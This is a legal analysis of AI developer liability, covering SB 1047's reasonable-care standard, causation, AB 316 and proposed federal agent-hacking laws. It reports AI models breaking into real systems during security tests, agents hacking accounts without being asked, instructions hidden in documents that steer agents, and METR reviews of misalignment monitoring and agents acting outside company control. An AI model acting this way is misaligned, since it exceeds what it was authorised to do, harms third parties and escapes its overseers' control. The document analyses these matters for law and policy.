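Statements made after an incident are more awkward. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. California's evidence code bars plaintiffs from using later safety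 improvements to prove negligence, so a jury might never hear about many of Anthropic's changes. But Anthropic added that it had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. A plaintiff would use that remark to show that the company knew about the faults before the incidents.

Hubinger's 10% estimate might not count as a statement by Anthropic in a California court, where the hearsay test is whether the employee had authority to speak for the employer. A plaintiff could still offer it to show that the company had been warned.

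A published safety framework shows which precautions the developer thought practical and worthwhile. If the developer then ignores the framework, a jury will probably hold that against it. Courts do not usually treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, though, because judges do not want to discourage companies from promising more than reasonable care requires. Following the framework is weaker evidence in the developer's favor, because the developer wrote it and can rewrite it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Calvin's criticism that the latest version of Anthropic's main safety policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In a negligence case, lawyers would compare the old and new versions and ask how the risk had changed between them. The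 frameworks that SB 53 requires developers to publish could serve as evidence in the same way.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. An official standard would be valuable evidence in most industries, but this one, as Choi points out, consists largely of broad principles such as safety, fairness and accountability. It leaves the choice of measurements and acceptable limits to "human judgment", and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". A developer could show that it had followed the framework with evidence of an orderly process, even if that process was bad at finding dangerous capabilities. A plaintiff would struggle to identify any part of the framework that a careless developer had clearly violated.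 SB 1047 would have required developers to "consider" guidance from NIST and other reputable bodies, along with industry best practice. Ignoring the guidance would have been a breach, but a developer could have read it, given reasons and done something else.

### SB 1047's four factors

The California Legislature gave courts some help with the standard. It listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

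- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

Suppose every frontier developer carelessly spends one afternoon testing whether a new model can attack electricity utilities. The grid developer commits to two afternoons in its protocol and keeps that commitment. An independent specialist testifies that a competent test takes six weeks.

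The grid developer does very well on faithfulness. A rival that promised six weeks of testing and completed five would do worse, although it had tested far more, so this factor taken alone rewards modest promises. The comparison with other developers also favours the grid company, because it tested for two afternoons and they tested for one. That comparison helps victims only if at least one developer is careful. Once a single company starts testing for six weeks, every other protocol looks inferior and the factor begins to push standards upward. The company with the most powerful model may also have no comparable developer to be measured against.

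The legislature did not limit the factor on the protocol's quality to a comparison with competitors, so the specialist's evidence that the test takes six weeks is directly relevant. In practice, much would depend on who testified. If nearly everyone who understands these tests works for a frontier developer, the court may hear testimony that two afternoons is more than enough.

Rigorous investigation would be the hardest factor for a careless industry to satisfy. It also addresses a problem that expert knowledge creates, which is that a developer that learns about a danger has to do more about it and so has some reason not to look. If the quality of the investigation counts, a developer cannot avoid liability by looking briefly and finding nothing when a serious investigation would have found something.

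The words "not conclusive" left the court free to find the grid developer careless even though it had kept its promises and done better than its rivals, much as Hand held the tugs liable without a settled custom against them. That freedom made liability uncertain for developers, since a company could follow the best protocol in the industry to the letter and still be found liable.

### Reasonable care and reasonable assurance

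The June version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" instead of reasonable care. The only explanation of the phrase in that summer's drafts was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. Auditors use the phrase to mean high but not absolute confidence that accounts contain no serious errors, and federal regulators use it when they decide whether a nuclear plant is safe enough to license.

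Reasonable care concerns what the developer did, while reasonable assurance concerns what it is in a position to know. The difference matters most when nobody can estimate the risk. A developer might run every established test, install every worthwhile safeguard, and still be unable to tell whether its model would help someone build a weapon. It would have a strong case that it took reasonable care, but it could not honestly claim reasonable assurance. Under the June wording, the developer's ignorance would have counted against it. The final wording would have required the attorney general to prove that the care was inadequate or the risk unreasonable, so ignorance would often have helped the developer.

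The August change therefore weakened the bill more than the similar wording suggests. The bill still covered more than a developer's effort, because it kept the separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But a court applying that ban would probably have gone back to weighing costs against expected harm to decide how much risk was unreasonable.

### Whether the standard is too vague

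A company that cannot tell in advance whether it has complied with a law has a fair complaint. It also has an argument under the US Constitution, because due process requires fair notice of what the law forbids. Choi offers some support for the complaint, arguing that reasonableness works well where people broadly agree about good practice, but that long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have left the field divided, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. But American businesses have operated under equally general duties for decades.

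The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it where no detailed safety rule applies and, as under SB 1047, can act before anyone is hurt. Courts have made the clause workable by requiring OSHA to identify the hazard, show that the employer or its industry recognised it, and point to a feasible way of reducing it. In *National Realty* (1973), a foreman had died when the machine he was riding on went out of control. A federal appeals court threw out the case against his employer because the government had not shown what practical steps the company should have taken.

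The same court upheld a case against SeaWorld in 2014, after a killer whale killed a trainer. No regulation covered trainers who perform with killer whales, and SeaWorld argued that it had lacked fair notice. The majority answered that the company's own incident reports and precautions showed that it recognised the danger. SeaWorld had already kept trainers out of the water with that whale, so it could have foreseen that the law might require more distance in other performances. A frontier developer's safety protocol could easily be used in the same way, as evidence that the developer recognised a danger and could have foreseen a duty to do more about it.

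The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its power over "unfair" business practices to police data security, although the statute doesn't mention passwords or firewalls. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment details belonging to more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it what security the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute. The statute required weighing the probability and size of the harm against the cost of stronger security, a test close to Hand's formula. After the second break-in, Wyndham could hardly have been surprised that a court might find its security inadequate.

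The FTC was less successful against LabMD, a small medical laboratory. An employee had installed file-sharing software that exposed the records of about 9,300 patients, and the commission ordered LabMD to adopt a reasonably designed security programme. In 2018 another federal appeals court set the order aside. The judges were willing to assume that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, but they objected that the order held the company to a standard of reasonableness without requiring or forbidding anything specific, so no court could fairly punish LabMD for disobeying it.

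These federal decisions would not have bound a California court interpreting SB 1047, but they suggest how it might have treated the objection. A general duty of reasonable care would probably have survived, but an injunction that only told a developer to take reasonable care might not have. The attorney general would therefore have needed to ask for a specific order, such as one requiring the developer to withdraw a model until it passed a named test.

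The precedents are less reassuring about the first catastrophe of its kind. SeaWorld knew of earlier incidents with killer whales, and Wyndham had already been hacked twice, so both had more than a theoretical estimate of the risk. A developer whose models had repeatedly broken out of test environments would similarly have little chance of pleading lack of notice if they later did serious damage. But if a harm had no near miss before it, the law could leave a developer unsure whether a $20 million precaution was compulsory. More precise drafting would help only if the legislature chose the precaution itself.

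### What evidence of care looks like in 2026

Courts would no longer have to rely only on a company's own account of its risks, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now reviews some of these accounts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

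That review would have been very damaging under the June draft of SB 1047, because a developer can hardly claim reasonable assurance when independent reviewers say they cannot confidently rule out the danger based on its case. Under a reasonable care standard, both sides could have used the review. Anthropic would have pointed out that outsiders agreed the risk was low, so very expensive precautions may not have been required. The attorney general would have replied that better monitoring costs little compared with a catastrophe, and that a company whose models are safe mostly because they are weak has to improve its safeguards before the models get stronger.

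A court would also want to know how much the reviewers had seen. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review. Even so, opposing lawyers would ask in cross-examination about any review that the company could have kept from being published.

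METR's work on another part of the report bears on whether Anthropic had followed its own policy. The company treats it as a warning sign if AI progress reaches twice the pace it had before AI began to speed up the work. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic thought its models had not reached that point, but was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer in that position might breach its protocol unintentionally by misjudging whether it had reached the threshold. METR had already criticised the equivalent argument in Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) later published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, which Anthropic could offer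 as evidence that it responds to criticism.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) offers an unusually detailed example for judging the rigour of a developer's investigations. It explains how the company looked for cases in which its models had reached real systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August while staff were gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others of similar or worse severity. A plaintiff would emphasise that an incident had gone unnoticed for seven months, while the company would emphasise the size of the second search and the fact that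 it had published its own mistake. A court could have weighed both arguments under the fourth of SB 1047's factors.

Comparing developers is harder, because they describe their risks in different ways. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) was a pilot attempt to assess several together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study, which covered a month from mid-February and assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would operate outside the companies' control. Regular assessments like this could give a court a better basis for comparing protocols than four sets of company documents.

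The public sees only part of this evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a lawsuit, a judge could order the company to hand over such material under confidentiality rules. Even the full record might not establish the probability. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

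## Proving that the developer caused the harm

To win a negligence claim against a careless developer, the victim must prove that the carelessness caused the loss. The victim must first show factual causation, meaning that the loss would not have happened but for the carelessness. But every event has countless factual causes. The blackout would not have happened if the utility had kept its control systems off the internet, or if the stranger had never been born. The victim must therefore also show proximate cause, meaning that the carelessness was closely enough connected to the loss to justify liability.

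### Would the blackout have happened anyway?

The right comparison is with a world in which the developer took reasonable care, and the model would usually still exist in that world. Suppose a court decides that the developer should have blocked requests about attacking industrial control systems. The ventilator patient's family must show that the block would probably have prevented the attack. The developer will answer that the stranger would have found a way around the block, used a rival's model, or eventually worked out the attack from textbooks.

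The best evidence is the record of what the stranger asked the model. If he failed for a month on his own and succeeded an hour after getting its answer, the family has a strong case. A company that serves the model from its own computers often has such records, and a court can order it to produce them. The developer of an open-weight model has none, because the stranger ran the model on his own machine.

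Many victims would be unable to identify a developer to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring developers to make their models' actions traceable, and the resulting records could have helped private plaintiffs too.

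### When another person's crime breaks the chain

Two California Supreme Court decisions from the 1950s show when the owner of a vehicle must guard against its misuse by others. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a driver left her key in the ignition of a parked car, and a thief took the car and injured someone in a crash. The court held that she was not liable. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a contractor left a bulldozer unlocked on a mesa overnight. Some young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it and jumped off, and it rolled down the hill and through a house. The court held that the contractor had to guard against meddlers, because a runaway bulldozer is extremely dangerous and someone was likely to tamper with it.

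The court discussed both cases in terms of duty, but the same reasoning applies to proximate cause. If the defendant's conduct is careless because a crime is likely, the crime does not excuse the defendant. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defendant must prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone was likely to exploit the situation to commit that type of crime.

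A model that can attack power grids is more like the bulldozer than the car, and the developer's safeguards show that it expected some users to attempt attacks. But a developer is liable only for the kind of harm whose risk made its conduct careless. If its only failing was weak screening of questions about power grids, and a user persuades the model to help defraud an elderly relative, the fraud is not that kind of harm.

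Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts also sometimes limit a company's responsibility for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. New York's highest court did so in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), after a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his building during New York City's 1977 blackout. The court held that he could not sue the electricity company, because his landlord was its customer for the lighting there and the company could not owe a duty to everyone in the city. A frontier developer would cite that case against the ventilator patient's family.

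### A rise from 2% to 6%

Suppose experts agree that someone with the stranger's skills had a 2% chance of causing the blackout without the model and a 6% chance with it. Reasonable safeguards would have kept the model from helping him at all. The attack succeeded and did $600 million of damage for which victims can sue.

An increase of four percentage points can matter because the court already knows that the attack succeeded. Of 100 such attackers using the model, six would succeed, and two of those six would have succeeded without it. The probability that the model made the difference is therefore (6 − 2) / 6, or about 67%.

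Under the ordinary more-likely-than-not test, 67% is enough, and the developer owes the whole $600 million. The test is met whenever the developer's carelessness more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. Only the ratio matters, so a rise from 0.002% to 0.006% also gives 67%. This makes factual causation easier to estimate than the probability in the Hand formula. An experiment comparing how people perform a task with and without a model can give some idea of the ratio, even if nobody knows how often real attacks succeed.

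Now suppose that even with reasonable safeguards, the stranger would have gotten enough help from the model to have a 4% chance of success. The developer's carelessness raised his chance only from 4% to 6%. The probability that it caused the harm is (6 − 4) / 6, or 33%, so the victims get nothing. The model is just as dangerous as before, but less of the danger comes from the developer's carelessness.

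California juries use a substantial-factor test, which the state's supreme court adopted for ordinary negligence cases in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). The defendant's conduct must have contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. This test usually gives the same result as the but-for test, because conduct is not normally a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

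They differ when either of two simultaneous causes would have been enough alone. If two attackers using different companies' models knocked out the same grid at the same moment, neither developer could avoid liability by blaming the other. California also relaxes the test for cancers caused by asbestos. Since *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), a plaintiff has had to show only that the defendant's product contributed substantially to the risk of the disease. If courts extended that rule to AI, the rise from 4% to 6% might be enough.

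Proportional liability would make the developer pay a share of the damage equal to the probability that its carelessness caused it.

| | Carelessness raised the chance from 2% to 6% | Carelessness raised the chance from 4% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that carelessness made the difference | 67% | 33% |
| More-likely-than-not test | $600 million | Nothing |
| California's substantial-factor test | $600 million | Probably nothing |
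| Proportional liability | $400 million | $200 million |

Over many cases, proportional liability charges developers for the harm their carelessness causes. Suppose 100 attackers cause six blackouts costing $3.6 billion in total. In the right-hand column, better safeguards would have prevented two of them, which cost $1.2 billion. Proportional liability would charge the developer $200 million for each of the six blackouts, or $1.2 billion in total, while the ordinary test would charge nothing. In the left-hand column, the ordinary test would charge for all six blackouts, although carelessness caused only four. The drawback of proportional liability is that every individual victim gets the wrong amount.

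California courts have accepted something similar only in unusual circumstances. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug could not tell which company had made it, and the state supreme court let them recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. Whether the drug could have caused their injuries was not in doubt. A California appeal court later refused to compensate a cancer patient for a reduced chance of survival after a late diagnosis, although several other states allow such claims. A victim of the blackout would probably need a new statute to recover a proportional share.

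### "Caused or materially enabled"

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), treated a harm as critical only if a covered model or a derivative "caused or materially enabled" it. The bill did not define that phrase. "Enabled" evidently includes helping a human criminal, so a third party's crime would not by itself have taken the resulting harm outside the bill. "Materially" excludes trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a ransom note.

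It is less clear whether the model's help had to be necessary for the harm. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder arguably enables the burglary, even if the burglar might otherwise have bought one. A court could have read the bill the same way, or followed the usual rule and asked whether the blackout would have happened without the model.

Either way, the phrase concerned what the model contributed, whereas negligence law concerns what the developer's carelessness contributed. In both columns of the table, the model tripled the stranger's chance compared with having no model. The blackout could therefore have counted as a critical harm even where better safeguards would probably not have prevented it. The developer's carelessness did matter for the main civil penalty, which depended on the harm or danger that the violation itself caused.

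The exclusion for publicly accessible information depended on whether an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information elsewhere, regardless of what the actual attacker could have done. Suppose a model gave an attacker the contents of a public manual that he would never have opened himself. The exclusion would have applied, even though he might not have succeeded without the model. If the attacker were instead an engineer who already had a utility's confidential manual, and the model repeated its contents, the exclusion would not have applied, even though he learned nothing. The attorney general would then have had to explain how the model's help was material.

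Most serious disputes would have concerned information that was public only in pieces. A model might gather facts from fifty technical papers, correct their mistakes and adapt the result to one utility's equipment. The developer would argue that every fact was already public, while the attorney general would argue that the finished plan was not and that no ordinary person could have assembled it. The attorney general's reading better fits the word "reasonably", and it also fits the purpose of the exclusion, which was to spare developers responsibility for what anyone could get from a library.

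The exclusion covered only information that a model produced. An agent that itself broke into the utility would probably have fallen outside it, even if every technique it used appeared in a textbook. The exclusion would therefore have protected developers less as models did more of the work themselves.

A separate exclusion applied to models combined with other software. Suppose the stranger connected the model to a program that scans the internet for exposed control systems. The harm would have counted if the model chose the targets and directed the scans, but not if it only arranged the results in a table.

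The exclusion's wording was awkward when a model and another program did separate jobs. A model might write the deceptive emails that get an attacker into the utility's network, and ready-made malware might then shut off the power. The exclusion depended on whether the model contributed to "the other software's ability" to do the harm, and the developer could have argued that the malware was just as capable without the emails. The attorney general's best answer would have been that the malware could not have harmed the utility without a way into its network.

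### Harm that no user asked for

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. Neither the user nor the developer intended the hacking. Proximate cause is easier to prove here because no human criminal intervened between the developer's conduct and the harm, and the AI agent's conduct cannot count as someone else's crime because the agent is not a legal person. The developer can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

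The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the idea to criminal law. A user may give an agent a lawful instruction without being able to foresee how the agent will carry it out. The developer may be unable to foresee it either, and the agent itself cannot be guilty of a crime.

California has closed part of this gap for civil claims. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no computing threshold, so it covers small models as well as frontier ones. It preserves other defences and expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

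Suppose the money-making agent emptied a pensioner's account. She still has to prove that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution and that the precaution would probably have prevented the theft. She does not have to explain why the model took the money, which the developer itself may not know. She could meet this burden by showing that a reasonable developer would have made the agent get a person's approval before logging in to a new account, and that the user would have refused. The developer can reply that nobody could have foreseen the theft, or that the user was careless to leave the agent unattended.

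AB 316 therefore does not make developers strictly liable. It may not change many results either, since developers were never likely to escape liability by arguing that their AI acted on its own. Its practical value is that it stops the developer and the user from both blaming the AI and leaving the pensioner with nobody to sue, though they can still blame each other.

The defence most likely to matter is that the harm was unforeseeable, and it is getting weaker. Only the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, not the exact steps that led to it. After several incidents in 2026, including the July attack on Hugging Face, a developer would struggle to call hacking by an agent unforeseeable. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance. Kajunju was discussing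 whether later incidents were "knowing" under criminal law, but the argument works better in negligence, where a developer only has to have been able to foresee the danger.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, assumes a human hacker. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that reports of OpenAI's summer incidents would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee had told the agents to hack anyone, and Johnson explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute for a charge.

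The next day Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, presented it as a way to hold both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the bill's main terms. It would amend the 1986 law to create criminal and civil liability for:

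- operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss;
- developers who fail to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and who know or should know that their agent is capable of it.

The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), published just before the announcement, described Hawley's plan as making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A "should know" standard is closer to negligence, and would let prosecutors charge a developer that failed to notice a danger. The difference matters because the bill carries criminal penalties, and Murphy emphasised prison in a news release.

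The knowledge requirement, as 葉 reports it, would rarely protect a frontier developer. These companies test their models' hacking skills and publish the results, so they know what the models can do. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. SB 1047 used the same standard but would have enforced it only through civil suits.

Other federal proposals would not change criminal law. Hawley's AI LEAD Act of 2025 would make developers liable when a "failure to exercise reasonable care" is a proximate cause of harm, as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026 to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends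 in January 2027 will lapse.

### Who should answer for misuse

One argument for leaving liability with the misuser is that the misuser is more to blame. The stranger chose to attack the utility, while the developer sold a general-purpose product that most customers use harmlessly. A reader's comment on *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball on Hyperdimensional, compares the usual defence to a gun seller telling a customer that the customer pulled the trigger. A developer that has to pay for its users' crimes may also refuse many legitimate requests, since the utility's own security staff need to ask a model much the same questions as an attacker does. Congress largely accepted this kind of argument for gun makers in 2005 and shielded them from most suits over criminal misuse.

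Ball doubts that users should carry all the risk. An outsider could hide instructions in a document that a company's AI agent reads, causing the agent to harm an uninvolved third party in a way the company could not have foreseen. Ball would prefer developers and business customers to divide foreseeable risks by contract, with terms for compensating third parties. Another reader objected that the central dispute over SB 1047 was about careless developers and injured people who have no contract with them. That objection is decisive in the grid case, because a criminal will not negotiate a contract that benefits his victims. Ball accepts that the proposal probably does not cover catastrophes on its own.

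The main reply is that the threat of paying damages may change what the developer does, even though it does nothing to deter a stranger from whom no court can collect. The developer chose the safeguards and, unless it published the weights, can still act after release. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators made a similar argument at the September hearing, saying that liability would give the makers and users of advanced models more reason to prevent attacks.

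This argument does not always support holding the developer liable. The utility might have prevented the blackout more cheaply by disconnecting its control systems from the internet. The developer's wealth does not justify liability by itself either, because a public fund or the victims' own insurance could also pay. The stronger argument for liability is that the developer could have prevented the attack at reasonable cost and did not.

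Under negligence law, the attacker and the developer can both be liable for the same loss. Suppose a California jury assigns 80% of the fault to the attacker and 20% to the developer. The warehouse lost $3 million of stock, and the patient's family is awarded $5 million for the loss of companionship. Under state law, the developer can be made to pay all of the warehouse's economic loss, but only 20% of the family's non-economic loss. If the attacker cannot pay, the developer owes $4 million of the $8 million total. If the developer's liability were instead limited to 20% of every loss, the warehouse would recover only $600,000 in that case.

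## The attorney general's civil action under SB 1047

SB 1047 let only the attorney general sue a developer for breaching its safety duties, so after the blackout, the warehouse and the ventilator patient's family would have had to bring their own negligence claims. Section 22606 of the bill that the California Legislature sent to Newsom set out the four factors for judging reasonable care in the attorney general's lawsuit, what the attorney general could recover, and two rules to stop developers from escaping payment.

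| What the attorney general could seek | Was harm or imminent danger required? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a developer, based on computing cost | Yes | 10% of the cost for a first violation, 30% for later ones |
| Penalty for silencing or punishing a whistleblower | No | $10,000 per employee, under the Labor Code |
| Penalty on an auditor or the operator of a computing cluster | No | $50,000 for an operator's first violation, $100,000 for later violations, $10 million for related violations together |
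| Injunction, or a declaration that conduct is unlawful | No, on the better reading | The judge's discretion |
| Damages | Yes, a loss | The size of the loss |
| Punitive damages | Yes, plus oppression, fraud or malice | No fixed amount |

The attorney general could also recover legal fees and ask for any other relief the court thought appropriate.

### The penalty beside a $500 million loss

If the grid developer had used $200 million of computing power to train its model, a court could have fined it up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one. If the blackout had caused $500 million of damage, just enough to count as a critical harm, those maximum fines would have equaled 4% and 12% of the loss.

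The calculation used the market price of cloud computing at the time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid. The 16 April draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) had used all non-labour costs of developing the model, which could have included the cost of buying data.

The bill did not define a "subsequent" violation. Suppose the developer skipped a required risk assessment, installed careless safeguards and then released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A court could have fined the developer up to $20 million if it treated all this as one violation, or up to $140 million if it counted three violations, one after another.

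A violation could trigger the penalty by causing harm far smaller than a critical harm, such as injury to one person or damage to one building. thezvi's shortest summary limits the fines to cases of critical harm, which is narrower than the bill's wording. The developer still had to have broken one of the bill's rules, most of which concerned the risk of a catastrophe. But if a developer had carelessly released a model that could attack power grids, and someone used the model to wreck the machinery in one small factory, the attorney general could have sought the full $20 million.

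Even so, the penalty alone would have given developers little reason to guard against a rare catastrophe. If a developer's carelessness has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one, a $20 million penalty adds $2,000 to its expected costs. Avoiding that would not justify spending $20 million on safeguards. If the same carelessness also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing minor harm, the expected penalty rises to about $2 million, which is still a tenth of the cost of the safeguards.

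*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argued that the penalty should depend on the risk a model creates rather than its training cost, because the two may be only weakly related. More efficient training has since strengthened this objection, because the developer of a cheaper but equally capable model would face a smaller maximum fine. However, the bill's formula would be easier for a court to apply, because it relies on market prices, whereas a penalty based on risk would require the court to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

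### Shell companies and contract terms

A developer might try to limit its liability by putting its model in a subsidiary with no other assets. If the attorney general then won $60 million, the subsidiary would go bankrupt and the parent company would keep its money. SB 1047 required courts to disregard such an arrangement and make the affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the whole sum from any of them.

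The attorney general would have had to show that the companies had set up the structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that the structure would frustrate recovery. A group that had separate subsidiaries for tax reasons could have argued that it had no such purpose. The rule also would not have helped if the whole group lacked the money to pay.

Developers might instead have tried to pass the cost to their customers. The grid developer's terms of service, for example, might have required every business customer to reimburse it for any liability under SB 1047. The bill would have voided such a term, along with any term that waived this liability or made it harder to enforce. Dean Ball's proposal that developers and business customers divide foreseeable risks by contract would therefore not have worked for liability under the bill. Insurance would probably have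 remained lawful, because the ban on shifting liability covered only deals made in exchange for access to the developer's products, and an insurer takes on the risk in return for a premium.

### Whose losses the damages covered

The final text allowed the attorney general to recover "monetary damages" without specifying whose losses they would cover. The California Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly privacy committee both summarised the spring drafts as providing damages "to persons aggrieved", which would have included the warehouse and the patient's family. The California Legislature dropped those words when it rewrote the clause on 3 July, and the August amendments did not restore them.

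The attorney general might have been limited to recovering the state's own losses, such as damage to equipment in a state hospital. Those losses might have included the cost of the emergency response. Public bodies usually cannot charge a wrongdoer for police or fire services without a statute that allows it, as a California appeals court held in *County of San Luis Obispo v. Abalone Alliance* (1986). The attorney general could have argued that SB 1047 was such a statute.

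The other possibility is that the attorney general could recover the victims' losses for them. thezvi seems to have assumed this, since his summary has the attorney general collecting damages for "the actual harm". This reading would have suited a law about catastrophes, in which the state's own losses may be a small part of the total. But California's antitrust law, which lets the attorney general sue for residents' losses, has rules for notifying them, letting them opt out and distributing the money. SB 1047 had no such rules. It sent penalties to a state fund but did not say where damages should go. If the attorney general had recovered the warehouse's $3 million and the warehouse had sued as well, the court would have had to find its own way to stop the developer from paying twice.

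Suppose the blackout does $500 million of damage, including $10 million to the state itself. For a first violation, the developer would owe the attorney general at most $30 million if damages cover only the state's losses, and up to $520 million if they cover everyone's. The narrower reading is probably stronger, because the legislature removed the only words that mentioned victims.

The bill allowed punitive damages under section 3294(a) of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, so ordinary carelessness would not have been enough. The section awards them "in addition to the actual damages". If the state had suffered no loss and could not claim for anyone else's, it might therefore have been unable to claim punitive damages either. Weil had complained that the spring draft did not explain when a court could award punitive damages or how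 large they should be. The reference to section 3294 resolved only the first point.

### What the state could do before anyone was hurt

Brookings wrote that, after the August amendments, the attorney general could sue a company only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. But thezvi thought that the large fines required harm or imminent risk, while the attorney general could still seek an injunction to make a developer fix a violation or stop. Anthropic (2024) read the bill the same way, and complained in a letter to Newsom on 21 August that the attorney general kept "broad authority to enforce the entire bill" through injunctions, even before any harm.

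The wording supports thezvi and Anthropic. Section 22606 allowed a civil action "for a violation of this chapter" and required harm or imminent danger only in the paragraph on the computing-cost penalty. The paragraph on injunctions was just "Injunctive or declaratory relief", with no conditions. The smaller penalties for auditors, cluster operators and whistleblower violations did not require harm either.

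The earlier drafts also weigh against Brookings' reading, which would have required a judge to restore a restriction that the legislature had removed. Under the July draft, a judge could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had hurt someone, damaged or taken property, or posed an imminent danger. The penalty had no such condition. In August the legislature moved the condition from injunctions to the penalty.

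Brookings' account is closer to the practical effect of the amendments. Before any harm occurred, the attorney general would have had no damages to claim and usually no large penalty to seek, and courts grant injunctions sparingly. But public authorities get them more easily than private plaintiffs do. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court set out the test for a government body seeking to stop a violation of a law that specifically provides for injunctions. If the government will probably win the case, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the judge weighs the two harms.

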